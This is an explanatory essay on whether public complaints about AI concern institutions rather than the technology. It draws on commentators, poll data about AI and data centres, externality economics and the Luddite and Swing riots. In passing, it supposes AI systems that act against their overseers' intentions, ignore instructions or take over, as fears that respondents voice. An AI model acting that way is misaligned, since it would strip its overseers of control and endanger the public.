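# Why public complaints about AI so often concern commerce, government and side effects rather than the technology itself

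## The claim, and the terms needed to judge it

Public criticism of artificial intelligence (AI) covers many issues, including chatbots that get facts wrong, jobs lost to automation, the use of writers' work to train models without payment, the noise and electricity demand of data centres (buildings full of computers that train and run AI models), and the fear of loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. A technology backlash is organised or widespread opposition to a new technology or to the way it is introduced.

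Some of this criticism has little to do with how AI works. A household whose electricity bill rises because a data centre has opened nearby would resent the increase just as much if an aluminium smelter had caused it. Several writers argue from cases like this that most complaints about AI are really about the economic system and the governments around it. If they are right, the remedies lie mostly in taxes, ownership and law, but if they are wrong, those remedies could all succeed without reducing the main dangers.

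### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version is a remark by the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang in a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein of the New York Times. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang was asked whether people should fear superintelligent AI that replicates itself. Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang talks about magic, AI, capitalism and superheroes* (2021) quotes his answer, in which he said he tended to think "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". He thought the same of most fears of technology, which he saw as anxiety about "how capitalism will use technology against us". He added that technology and capitalism have been so entangled that it is hard to tell them apart.

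People who repeat the remark often drop both the "I tend to think" and the question Chiang was answering. He was talking about superintelligence, not layoffs or power bills, more than a year and a half before the release of ChatGPT. Of all the fears about AI, the fear of superintelligence looks least like a fear about capitalism. Chiang also had a separate reason not to take that fear at face value. In a New Yorker essay from the same period, as Olsen recounts, he argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better versions of themselves, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. Someone who finds the danger credible has less reason to look for a different fear beneath it.

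Five years later the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, his co-author on the book *Rewiring Democracy*, turned the remark into a way of sorting problems. Schneier had already told an interviewer, in TechSpective's *Most AI Problems Are Really Capitalism Problems* (2026), that "a lot of people's problems with AI are actually not AI problems". In their August 2026 essay, *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, they list these technological problems: systems lack context, mix up facts, fall for stupid tricks, flatter their users, or answer confidently without the knowledge to back it up. They list other questions under market incentives: whether AI benefits people broadly, who pays for its energy, how much it damages the environment, and whether developers take content and revenue from publishers. On this basis they favour taxes and antitrust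 enforcement over pauses in research.

Schneier and Sanders list flattery as a technological problem, but they give a commercial reason for its persistence, which is that developers choose to train models that please users. A developer with no stake in pleasing users might have trained much of the flattery out. A defect can therefore be in the software and persist because of a business model, which makes it hard to place in only one of the scheme's two categories.

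Their main example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could free the doctor to spend more time listening and explaining things to each patient. Or the practice's managers could give that doctor five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. Which happens, they write, depends on market incentives, not on the technology.

Suppose five doctors each see 20 patients in an eight-hour day, which allows 24 minutes per patient, and half of that time goes on notes and forms. If a software assistant took over all the paperwork, each patient would get 24 minutes of the doctor's attention rather than 12. With the same software, the managers could instead keep one doctor for all 100 patients, at just under five minutes each, and save four salaries.

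In the second arrangement, patients lose as well as doctors, because each patient gets five minutes of attention instead of 12. To avoid that loss while still treating 100 patients, the assistant would have to do much of the examining and explaining too. The technology therefore limits the managers' options, even if incentives determine which one they choose. The pressure to see more patients also need not come from profit. A tax-funded hospital with a long waiting list and a tight budget might give each doctor more patients, and the people on the list might be grateful. The example varies the whole set of arrangements under which people use the tool, and "capitalism" is too narrow a word for that. Schneier and Sanders offer no data on what real practices have done with such assistants, so the example shows only that both outcomes are conceivable.

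### Five kinds of complaint

An institutional complaint here means an objection to the ownership, pay, rules or government surrounding a technology, which different arrangements could resolve. A complaint about the technology itself would remain no matter who owned the technology, how its gains were shared or what rules applied. There are several kinds of institutional complaint, and the medical practice can illustrate each.

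- Distribution of gains: how owners, workers and customers divide the income and savings from a technology. The four dismissed doctors object that the practice's owners kept their salaries.
- Ownership: who controls the technology, or something it depends on. Suppose one company supplies the assistant to every practice in the country. Doctors may object to its power over their work even while the price is low and the service good.
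- Side effects: costs that fall on outsiders. People who live beside the data centre that runs the assistant hear its cooling fans all night, and they may never have been patients of the practice.
- Government: whether public authorities can write sensible rules and enforce them. A patient may think the assistant could be safe under inspection and have no faith in the inspectors.
- The technology itself. The assistant invents a drug interaction that does not exist, or a patient holds that only a human being should deliver a diagnosis of cancer.

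One person can hold all five at once, and people who agree that the trouble is institutional can still disagree about which institution is responsible. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (July 2026), Schneier and Sanders applauded communities for debating whether data centres' benefits outweigh their drawbacks, but worried that focusing on the buildings obscures the concentration of power in AI companies. The dispute is over whether to focus on side effects or ownership, since a company could eliminate the noise and compensate every neighbour yet remain just as dominant.

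### The changed-institutions test

We can sort a complaint by imagining that the technology kept all its abilities and defects but had different owners, different rules and a different way of sharing its gains. We then ask whether the person who complained would still complain. The complaint may disappear, remain or change form.

For this test, "different rules" cannot include a ban, because almost any complaint about a technology would disappear if the technology were removed. The imagined arrangement also need not be achievable. A complaint that would disappear under a perfectly honest government is institutional, even though the problem may never be fixed.

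An easy case is the publisher who objects that an AI company trained a model on its articles without permission or payment. An alternative already exists. Schneier and Sanders describe Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built on existing public computers, using hydropower and only data validated as licensed for AI. The publisher has no such grievance against Apertus, which is a language model of the same general kind, so changing the rules on permission and payment would remove the complaint.

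Most of Chiang's own unease does seem to depend on institutions. In *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem* (Crockett, 2025), he said he would be much more optimistic about technology "if we could prevent it from making a few people extremely rich". But he also raised an objection that would remain even if every artist were fully compensated. In a conversation about AI-generated images, someone had asked him whether, supposing AI made better art than people do, society should reject it just to protect artists' livelihoods. He did not accept the premise. He said that nobody cares which kind of wrench tightened a bolt, but art depends on the context in which someone made it.

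The hard case is work that AI makes cheaper and duller. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking the big AI companies partly into public ownership. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) replies that this would change nothing important, because AI is "designed to cheapen labor and concentrate power". If the state bought the AI company, a translator who now corrects machine output at half her old rate would still earn half, because her employer would still want cheap text. A change of owner alone would therefore not resolve her complaint.

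The test also allows changes to rules and pay-outs. If the law gave translators a share of the savings large enough to restore her income, she would no longer have a complaint about pay. She might well still object to the character of the work, because she spends her days tidying sentences she would once have written and has little use for a skill that took her ten years to acquire. The law could also let translators decide when to use the software, but if they decided never to use it, the technology would no longer be in the workplace and the test would not apply. Jacobin's word "designed" raises a deeper difficulty. If employers' wishes shaped a tool, its design may still reflect them under public ownership, and then it is unclear whether anyone can change the institutions while holding the technology fixed.

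### Side effects and prices

Economists have a more exact vocabulary for side effects. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision or transaction that caused it. For costs, the relation is

social cost = private cost + external cost

where the private cost is what the producer pays and the external cost is what everyone else bears. CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, a textbook chapter, works this through for an imaginary Caribbean island where banana growers use a pesticide that kills fish. At an output of 80,000 tons a year, the last ton costs the growers $400 and costs the fishermen $275 in lost catch, so its social cost is $675. Bananas sell for $400 a ton. The growers expand to 80,000 tons, the point at which one more ton would cost them as much as it brings in. The island as a whole has spent $675 to earn $400 on that last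 ton. Output at which the price covers the full social cost is far lower, 38,000 tons.

In the chapter's next case, a single company owns both the plantations and the fisheries. The dead fish would appear in its own accounts, so it would choose 38,000 tons without any new law. This is close to a changed-institutions test with numbers, since the pesticide and the sea stay the same. The damage shrinks a great deal but does not reach zero, because at 38,000 tons some pollution is still worth its cost to the company, and anyone who objects to poisoning fish at all still has a complaint.

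The standard remedies also change the rules, and *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes two of them. Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920 that governments tax polluters according to the harm they do to others. Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that the parties could sometimes settle the matter by paying one another, provided that property rights are clear, bargaining takes little time or money, and neither side knows much more than the other. Because such remedies leave the technology in use, complaints about side effects usually count as institutional, even when the effect itself is physical, such as smoke.

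Pesticide, smoke and noise are real externalities because they destroy something or directly make someone's life worse. A pecuniary externality works only through prices. When city people buy second homes in a village, house prices rise and young villagers cannot afford to stay, though nobody has damaged any houses. A large data centre can cause both kinds. Its generators may pollute the air, and its demand for electricity may raise the price for everybody on the same grid.

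Economists treat pecuniary and real externalities differently because a pecuniary externality moves money from one group to another without changing the total, while a real one, such as smoke that harms a neighbour, causes a loss that nobody else gains. Suppose the households of a town buy 1,000 megawatt-hours a month at $100 each, and new demand pushes the price to $110. If they use the same amount, they pay $10,000 more a month, and the sellers receive $10,000 more for the same electricity. The higher price is also useful because it encourages people to save power and companies to build more capacity. In *Public Policy Toward Pecuniary Externalities*, Holcombe and Sobel (2001) argue that pecuniary externalities do not misallocate resources and that markets need them to work efficiently. They also observe that the political process does not distinguish pecuniary externalities from real ones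 and often tries to prevent them, which in their view does misallocate resources.

That argument is about totals, and it assumes that markets otherwise work well. The household still has $10 less. Many people also judge price rises by a different standard, as *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) found in telephone surveys in Toronto and Vancouver. Of 107 respondents, 82% said it was unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. But 79% of 101 respondents found it acceptable for a grocer to raise the price of lettuce by 30 cents a head when his wholesale cost had risen by the same amount. In another case, 75% of 151 respondents accepted that a landlord with rising costs could raise the rent, even if a tenant on a fixed income would then have to move.

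The respondents objected to a firm using a shortage to gain at its customers' expense, rather than simply to high prices or hardship. Kahneman and colleagues' "cardinal rule of fair behavior" is that nobody should gain merely by imposing an equal loss on someone else. An economist adding up gains and losses would count such an exchange as no net change, yet it is exactly what the respondents condemned. The surveys are forty years old and concern shops, landlords and employers, so applying them to electricity is a guess. The data-centre case also involves a third party, since the newcomer that drives up the price is not the company that collects it. But the guess would explain why people are angrier when their bills rise because of a rich technology company than when they rise by the same amount after a cold winter.

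### Three ways to read the claim

"Most fears about AI are fears about capitalism" could be a claim about what causes people's fears, which fears are justified, or how often people voice each kind of complaint. Evidence for one of these claims gives little support to the others.

Chiang's phrase "best understood as" implies a claim about causes. Blix and Glimmer (2025), in *Why We Fear AI*, take this causal reading furthest, applying it even to fears of human extinction. They first consider the cynical explanation that companies talk up the danger to make their products seem powerful. They think this is partly true, but that it doesn't explain why the stories grip people who have nothing to sell. They explain the fears by social class instead. If Chiang is right, they reason, then a billionaire such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, must have different nightmares from a union member,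 because Schmidt is far more likely to use the technology than to have it used against him.

This hypothesis is interesting, but it can easily become untestable. If every stated fear of runaway machines counts as a disguised fear of employers, no answer anyone gives could count against it. To be testable, it has to predict, for example, that people with insecure jobs fear extinction more than otherwise similar people with secure jobs, or that their fear subsides when their protection at work improves.

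Whether a fear is justified is a separate question from what causes it, because people can fear a real danger for irrelevant reasons. A woman may worry about the dam above her village mainly because she hates the water company, and the dam may still be cracked. Chiang's ExxonMobil argument, from the interview with Crockett, does bear on justification. He asks us to imagine an AI that does exactly what its owner tells it, and whether we would want ExxonMobil to have it. The example is a good reason to think that obedient machines would not be enough to make people safe, but it doesn't show that obedience is unnecessary. A powerful system that ignored its instructions would be dangerous in the hands of an elected government too.

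The last of the three, the count, is difficult because the same answer can express different complaints. Someone who says "AI will take my job" may mean the lost income, which is a complaint about distribution, or the power it gives the employer, which is closer to ownership. They may also mean that they would miss the work itself, like the translator on full pay. A pollster who records only the first answer cannot tell these apart, so the total for each kind of complaint depends on who sorts the answers.

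## What people say when pollsters ask about AI

When Americans explain in their own words why they think AI is risky, few mention companies, pay or inequality. The most useful evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, which surveyed 5,023 US adults between June 9 and 15, 2025. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) report in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked about half of this group, 1,515 people, to write their main reason in their own words. It then sorted the replies into categories, and one reply could go into several.

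The largest category, at 27%, was the erosion of human abilities and connections. Most of those replies said that AI makes people dependent, lazy or less inclined to think. Another 18% named damage to accurate information, 17% concerns about people's ability to control AI, and 11% misuse such as scams and hacking. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel W173* (2025), the full table of questions and answers, lists the less common reasons. Only 9% named job loss. Distrust of AI or technology companies also came to 9%, but most of that was distrust of AI, and just 2% named the companies. Inequality and environmental harm came to 2% each.

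The survey answers count against Chiang's remark if we read it as a claim about how often people voice each kind of complaint. This is also true of the answers from people who rate AI's benefits as low. Pew asked 421 of them why, and 32% named the erosion of abilities and connections, 7% job loss and 1% inequality. Of 687 people who rated the benefits as high, 41% said AI makes people more efficient, while only 3% mentioned economic gains or filling gaps in the workforce. Pew's wording may explain some of this, because it asked about risks and benefits "for society as a whole", which may lead people to think more about human character than about their own finances.

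The order of the questions may have pushed the answers the same way. If Pew asked its questions in the order it prints them, people had answered questions about telling AI-made pictures from human ones, about how much control they have over AI in their own lives, and about whether people's ability to do things on their own will get worse before they reached the open question. None of the earlier questions mentioned jobs, prices or companies. The three most common replies to the open question concerned abilities, accurate information and control. People tend to answer an open question with whatever is already on their minds, so the earlier questions may have prompted some of those replies. Pew could find out how many by asking half of its sample the open question first.

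### Sorting Pew's answers

Applying the changed-institutions test to Pew's more specific categories gives these results:

| Reason for rating the risks high | Share of respondents | Does the complaint remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | 9% | Mostly no |
| Privacy and security | 3% | Mostly no |
| Distrust of technology companies | 2% | No |
| Inequality | 2% | No |
| Environmental harm | 2% | Mostly no |
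| Difficulty telling what is real | 11% | Unclear |
| Scams, hacking and other misuse | 11% | Unclear |
| No control over AI | 8% | Unclear |
| Misinformation | 6% | Unclear |
| Dependence, laziness, less thinking | 22% | Mostly yes |
| AI taking over | 9% | Yes |
| AI unproven or untrustworthy | 6% | Mostly yes |
| AI mistakes | 3% | Yes |
| People becoming less human | 3% | Yes |

The institutional complaints at the top add up to 18%, and the technology complaints at the bottom add up to 43%. The institutional total reaches a majority, 54%, only if the unclear rows are included. These totals are upper limits, because some people gave more than one reason. However, 16% gave no reason, and excluding them raises the 18% to 21% and the 54% to 64%.

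The answer is unclear in rows where rules can reduce the harm but not remove it. A swindler who uses AI to imitate a grandson's voice is already breaking the law, and would continue even if the state owned the software. But banks could check large transfers more carefully, and the law could require developers to make voice-copying harder. Honest publishers would obey a law requiring labels on AI-made pictures, but propagandists would not, so that law too would only reduce the harm.

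Dependence is the largest single row, and the hardest to explain as a complaint about institutions. One woman in her thirties told Pew that much of humanity is "inclined to seek the path of least resistance", and that overcoming obstacles forms character. Someone who lets a chatbot write all his letters gets out of practice whether a company or a ministry runs it. A different business model might slow the decline, because a developer that earns more from heavier use has little reason to encourage people to do without its product. But the woman's complaint is mainly about what people do when a task becomes easy, and no tax or change of owner would alter that.

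Some replies contain both kinds of complaint. Kennedy and colleagues quote a man in his sixties, one of the 17% who worried about control, who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." That is a complaint about government, and faster legislation would largely satisfy it. He also expected the technology to "outpace our ability to anticipate outcomes", which is partly about the technology itself. Pew's control category also includes people who fear that AI will take over, some of whom would not feel any safer under even the best government.

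Even "AI taking over" is ambiguous. A respondent who typed those words might have meant a machine that disobeys its makers, or self-checkouts at the supermarket. Pollsters could settle many of these cases by then asking whether the person would still object if the technology were safe and its gains widely shared, as researchers do in experiments on moral opposition.

### What people say about data centres

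People give quite different reasons when the question is about a data centre. Between March 2 and 18, 2026, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether they would favour or oppose a data centre in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S." *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 71% opposed it, including 48% who strongly opposed it. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. In April, Gallup asked members of its web panel for their reasons in an open question. The March survey covered 1,000 adults and the April one 2,054, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Ai data centers gallup survey 70 percent opposition* (2026).

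Half of the opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, with 18% naming water and 18% energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth raised concerns about local quality of life, such as traffic or better uses for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs such as higher utility bills. Nearly all of these complaints concern side effects, so they support the institutional claim.

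Jones says only that most of the remaining opposition comes from concerns about AI. The news site Zeale gives the figures: 14% of opponents had negative views of AI, 13% had specific concerns such as misuse, ethics and privacy, and 12% worried about jobs or AI replacing workers. Zeale concludes that the opposition appears to come from environmental and local concerns "rather than objections to AI itself". Those concerns are the most common, but if the first two groups do not overlap, 27% of opponents named AI for reasons other than jobs, which is too large a share to ignore.

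Worry about the environment can't fully explain the opposition either. Jones reports that 78% of people who worry about the quality of the environment oppose a local data centre, but so do 52% of those who don't.

Other polls rank the reasons similarly. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from July in which energy and water led the reasons for opposing data centres, with dislike of AI far below them. Under a fifth of respondents made plainly institutional complaints in Pew's survey, but at least half did when pollsters in the same country, within a year, asked about data centres. The difference is largely due to the change of question. Whether most complaints about AI are institutional therefore depends partly on whether a complaint about a data centre counts as a complaint about AI.

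People's opinions of AI depend as much on what it is used for as on whether the question is about software or buildings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found people more supportive where AI seems to add to human capacity, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical where it seems to replace judgement or threaten rights, as in surveillance. It also notes that trust in a diagnostic system may come partly from trust in the health service that uses it. If so, a patient who tells a pollster that she distrusts medical AI may mostly distrust the hospital.

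### Reasons people volunteer and reasons they accept

Fixed lists give much larger numbers than open questions. For ABC News and the Washington Post, Ipsos (2026) surveyed 2,545 US adults from October 9 to 13, 2026, with a margin of error of 2 points. As ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports, the poll offered people a set of possible consequences and asked how great the risk of each was as AI grows. The shares who said "high risk" were:

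- AI hacking secure computer systems: 73%
- the elimination of many jobs: 65%
- people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI: 62%
- increasing economic inequality: 54%
- human extinction: 33%

In 2025, 9% of worried people gave job loss as the main reason for their worry, while in 2026, 65% of all adults considered it a high risk. The difference in dates explains little of that gap. In Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI, concerned* (2026), 71% of 3,488 adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, but 64% already expected this in August 2024, ten months before so few people named jobs in answer to Pew's open question.

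Most of the difference must come from the form of the question. Pew's open question asked for the main reason, and someone can be sure that AI will destroy jobs and still think the loss of independent thought is worse. Expecting fewer jobs is also not quite a complaint, since people might welcome a shorter working life if their income didn't fall. The gap is similar for privacy. Only 3% gave it as their main reason in 2025, but when the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about it directly in the summer of 2026, 69% expected AI to have a negative effect on personal privacy and data security.

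In June 2026, the University of Virginia surveyed about 3,200 adults, using both open questions and a list of suggested factors. Its *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) reports that 65% opposed a data centre in their local area, though most of those who did not support one named a payment that would change their minds. When opponents explained their reasons freely, their most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment". The researchers also asked how far each of five factors, including AI development, had influenced people's judgement, and close to 80% of opponents said that all five had played a part. AI was not what came to mind first, but most opponents agreed that it mattered once the researchers suggested it. However, someone who had barely thought about AI could still say that it had influenced them a little.

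Lists of suggested answers can inflate institutional complaints in the same way. In a survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consultancy Milltown Partners, described in Fortune (2026), 67% pointed to rising energy bills as a reason to oppose data centres, and 59% complained that the gains from AI would go mainly to corporations. When Gallup let people answer in their own words, all economic reasons combined came to about a fifth.

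Sometimes pollsters introduce the complaint in the question. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data centre in their area. Support dropped to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. Those answers are good evidence that people care about higher bills, but they don't show how many would have thought of them unprompted.

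An open question measures what comes to mind first, and a list measures how many people agree with each item. Neither measures how much a complaint matters to the person making it. The two economic items on the ABC list, jobs and inequality, rank second and fourth, so they don't dominate it. Extinction comes last, but a person who thinks it unlikely may still care about it more than anything else on the list, because it would be so much worse.

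ABC News reports that similar majorities at every income level saw a high risk that AI would increase inequality. Views differed far more by party, with 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans seeing a high risk. These results fit poorly with a simple version of Blix and Glimmer's claim that fears of AI stem from social class, though income is only a rough measure of class in their sense. A well-paid programmer and the owner of a small shop may earn the same but have very different reasons to fear AI.

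### Opposition to data centres rose while views of AI did not

The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked the same questions twice in 2026, from February 17 to March 20 and again from June 16 to July 19. About 1,300 people took part each time. Opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61%, according to *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026). The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, and the share who expected AI's effect on the country to be negative fell from 42% to 39%. Either of the smaller changes could easily be due to chance.

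Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives separate results for the 1,241 people who took part both times. Opposition among them rose by 12.5 points (95% confidence interval 9.0 to 16.1), so the overall rise was not due to a change in who answered. Their demand for more regulation may also have grown a little, by an estimated 3.4 points, but the interval (−0.3 to 7.1) includes zero.

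Opposition to data centres grew over those four months, but Annenberg found no growth in dislike of AI that could explain it. A likelier cause is something about data centres themselves, such as new projects, news about bills or the protests that had spread to dozens of states. That fits the institutional claim well, but it explains only the rise. The 49% who already opposed data centres in the spring could have included many people who disliked AI.

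Groups that are more negative about AI are not always much more opposed to data centres. In the summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected its effect on the country to be negative, against 29% of frequent users, but opposition to a local data centre was similar, at 64% of non-users and 60% of frequent users. Age groups differed on both questions. Adults under 30 were more negative about AI than those aged 65 and over (47% against 30%) and more opposed to data centres (70% against 57%).

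Four months is also a short time. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI over the year, after two years of improving attitudes. Pew found that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose only from 50% to 52% between June 2025 and June 2026, but from 47% to 55% among those under 30. Dislike of AI and dislike of data centres may therefore have been growing together, at least among young adults. An Associated Press-NORC poll, covered in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026), found that concern about AI's environmental effects also grew over the year.

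The Annenberg and Gallup surveys look contradictory at first. In nearly the same weeks of early 2026, Annenberg found 49% against a local data centre and Gallup found 71%. The main difference is that Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed one, and 30% did. If we count only those who took a side, the gap almost closes:

Annenberg: 49 / (49 + 21) = 70% opposed

Gallup: 71 / (71 + 27) = 72% opposed

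Gallup's question also said that the data centre would support AI, while Annenberg's didn't mention AI. If the word alone put many people off, Gallup should have found clearly more opposition among those who took a side, but it didn't. The comparison is imperfect because Annenberg's respondents had just answered several questions about AI. Still, it suggests that mentioning AI adds little to the opposition that a large building using a lot of water would attract anyway.

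### Fear of extinction in America and Europe

The fear of extinction is the hardest to call institutional, and the share of people who report it depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. The 33% in the October ABC poll chose "high risk". In September, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. People who thought the risk was moderate would count only towards the September figure, so the lower October figure doesn't necessarily mean the public had become less worried.

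This fear, the complaint that fits the institutional claim least, is also common outside the United States. The polling firm Public First asked about it in six Western countries for Politico. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité* (Loupia, 2026) reports that 62.3% of French respondents saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Of the six countries, only Germany and Spain had clearly lower shares. It is harder to say whether the other complaints are as common abroad, because research on the subject covers the United States more than any other country. In Biały and colleagues' review, 28% of the papers covered the United States, while Germany came next with under 10%.

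People worldwide are also less negative about AI than Americans are. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found nearly equal levels of excitement and nervousness about AI, often in the same people. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 9% of Americans were more excited than concerned.

In the United States, the fear of extinction has also become more political. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it in 2023. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives. Both groups live with the same AI systems, so the systems alone can't explain the difference. Liberals may have come to distrust the companies and the government in charge of AI, which would support Chiang's idea that a fear of machines can really be a fear of the people who control them. Or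 they may have taken AI researchers' warnings more seriously than conservatives did.

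## Who gains and who loses

Few Americans gave job loss as their main reason for worrying about AI, but most called it a high risk once pollsters suggested it. The underlying complaint is usually about who gets the gains. A machine can make a country richer while making some of its people poorer, and usually nobody has to compensate them. People complained about this long before AI, and for some earlier machines historians and economists can trace who lost, how much, and what they did about it.

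### How output can rise while some people lose

Most jobs consist of several tasks. When a machine takes over some of these tasks, employers need fewer workers for them, so wages or employment in that trade fall. But lower costs may increase sales so much that the firm needs more people for the remaining tasks, and a growing economy creates new tasks that people do better than machines. Crafts (2020) summarises this theory in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* and notes that workers may be slow to move into the new tasks.

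Whether a new machine leaves workers without jobs depends largely on how far sales can grow. Crowds burned the first spinning jennies when they appeared around Blackburn and Bolton in 1768 and 1769. Griffin recounts in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* that the resistance soon faded because the cotton industry was expanding fast enough to employ the people the jennies had displaced. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, could not expand in the same way, because a farmer with a cheaper way to thresh still had only one harvest a year.

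Suppose a farmer pays ten men £10 each to thresh his grain by hand over the winter. If he hires a machine for £30 that does the same work with two men, his bill falls from £100 to £50. Competition forces him to pass on £20 of the saving to people who buy grain, and he keeps £30. The other eight men find other winter work, but it pays only £5 each.

| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Farmer | +£30 |
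| Grain buyers | +£20 |
| Eight dismissed men | −£40 |
| Total | +£10 |

Total output has risen, because the men's new work is worth £40 and the machine costs £30. The farmer and his customers could pay the eight men £40 and still be £10 better off. Many economists would call the change efficient because the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. In this village the winners don't compensate them. No law requires the farmer to pay, and each grain buyer has saved a few pennies without knowing who lost.

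If there is no other winter work, the eight men lose £80 between them. The farmer and his customers still gain £50, so the village is £30 worse off. The farmer hires the machine anyway, because his bill is the same whether or not the men find other work. The men could get the work back only by accepting less than half their old pay.

The radical journalist William Cobbett argued both for and against labour-saving machines at different times. Griffin writes that in 1816 Cobbett told the Luddites that employers who saved on wages would spend the money on wages elsewhere. By 1831 he had turned against threshing machines. The men they replaced were doing "useless work with half a belly-full" instead of moving to better jobs, and he thought they might as well be threshing.

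### What the Luddites broke

"Luddite" now means a person who dislikes new technology, but the Luddite movement began with attacks on the stocking frame, a machine that was about two hundred years old. Saylor Academy's *Machine-Breaking in England and France* dates the movement from 1811 to 1817. Most knitters in Nottinghamshire rented their frames from their employers. In February and March 1811, some of them broke into workshops in the village of Arnold, removed the jack-wires from the frames and left them in local churches as leverage.

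According to Griffin, the knitters wanted fair rates for their work, the employment of properly apprenticed workers, payment in money instead of goods, and an end to the use of large frames for cheap, low-quality stockings. When the employers refused, a crowd broke about 60 frames in Arnold in one night. A public meeting later that month resolved to restore the old rates of pay. After a few more attacks, the district was quiet until the autumn. The promise of better pay had calmed most of the knitters while the frames remained, which makes the episode a rough test of changing institutions without changing the technology.

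Attacks resumed when trade worsened and employers made more use of new, wider frames, which let them replace men with lower-paid women. In November, a group broke into the house of a hosier named Hollingworth and destroyed all his wide frames but left the standard ones alone. Luddites later broke some standard frames too, where employers paid reduced wages or had women work them. They chose their targets by the terms of employment, but they were partly defending men's hold on the trade, so the distribution they wanted was not fair to everyone.

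Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called this kind of protest "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters were scattered across many villages and had no strike funds. An employer could usually find somebody else to do their work, but not if the frames were broken. Northumberland miners had used the same method in the 1740s, when they burned machinery at the pit-heads and won a sizeable pay rise. They did not object to the machinery, which they needed for their own work. Hobsbawm wanted to defend early workers' movements against the charge of blind rage, so he had a motive to emphasise the calculated attacks. But Griffin, drawing on decades of later research, reaches much the same view of the Midlands.

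That account does not fit all the Luddites. In Yorkshire their main target was the shearing frame, which trimmed the surface of woollen cloth and took over the work of highly skilled men called croppers. In Lancashire it was the power loom. London silk weavers had rioted as early as 1675 against looms that let one man do the work of nearly twenty. A small pay rise could not have settled these disputes, because the employers no longer needed most of the men.

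Hobsbawm accepts that workers felt strongly about labour-saving machines, but he argues that they were defending their jobs and their customary standard of living, in which he includes freedom and dignity. His best evidence is that they fought some new machines and methods but largely accepted others. Printers made little trouble over power presses after 1815, but fought later typesetting machines that threatened to downgrade them. Coal miners, who had a reputation for rioting, did not resist new methods such as blasting, which made them more productive and left their position unchanged. If these workers had objected to machines as such, we would expect them to have fought these changes too.

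A better comparison would look at the same machine in places where people worked differently. The case of the scribbling engine, which prepared wool for spinning, comes close to that. Griffin reports that Yorkshire accepted it after some early opposition, while resistance in the west of England lasted much longer. In Yorkshire, workers in small workshops did scribbling as one of several jobs, so the engine took over only part of their work. In the west, wealthy clothiers employed specialists who did nothing else, and the engine took away the specialists' whole trade.

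### The Swing riots

In August 1830, labourers in east Kent began breaking threshing machines. By 1832, southern and eastern England had seen the largest wave of unrest in the country's history. It became known as the Swing riots, after the signature on many of the threatening letters sent during the unrest. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, count more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 threshing machines.

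The labourers had a measurable grievance. Threshing had supplied up to half of their winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. Winter unemployment was 7.6% in places where the machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment was the same in both.

Caprettini and Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the riots by comparing 9,674 parishes. They located the machines by searching 118,758 newspaper issues for advertisements that mentioned them and by consulting agricultural surveys. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

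That comparison alone cannot show how far the machines caused the riots. Farmers who feared a riot may have decided not to buy a machine, which would make the machines' effect look smaller than it was. Some other feature of a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. The records are also very incomplete. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of these had appeared in newspaper advertisements for the machines.

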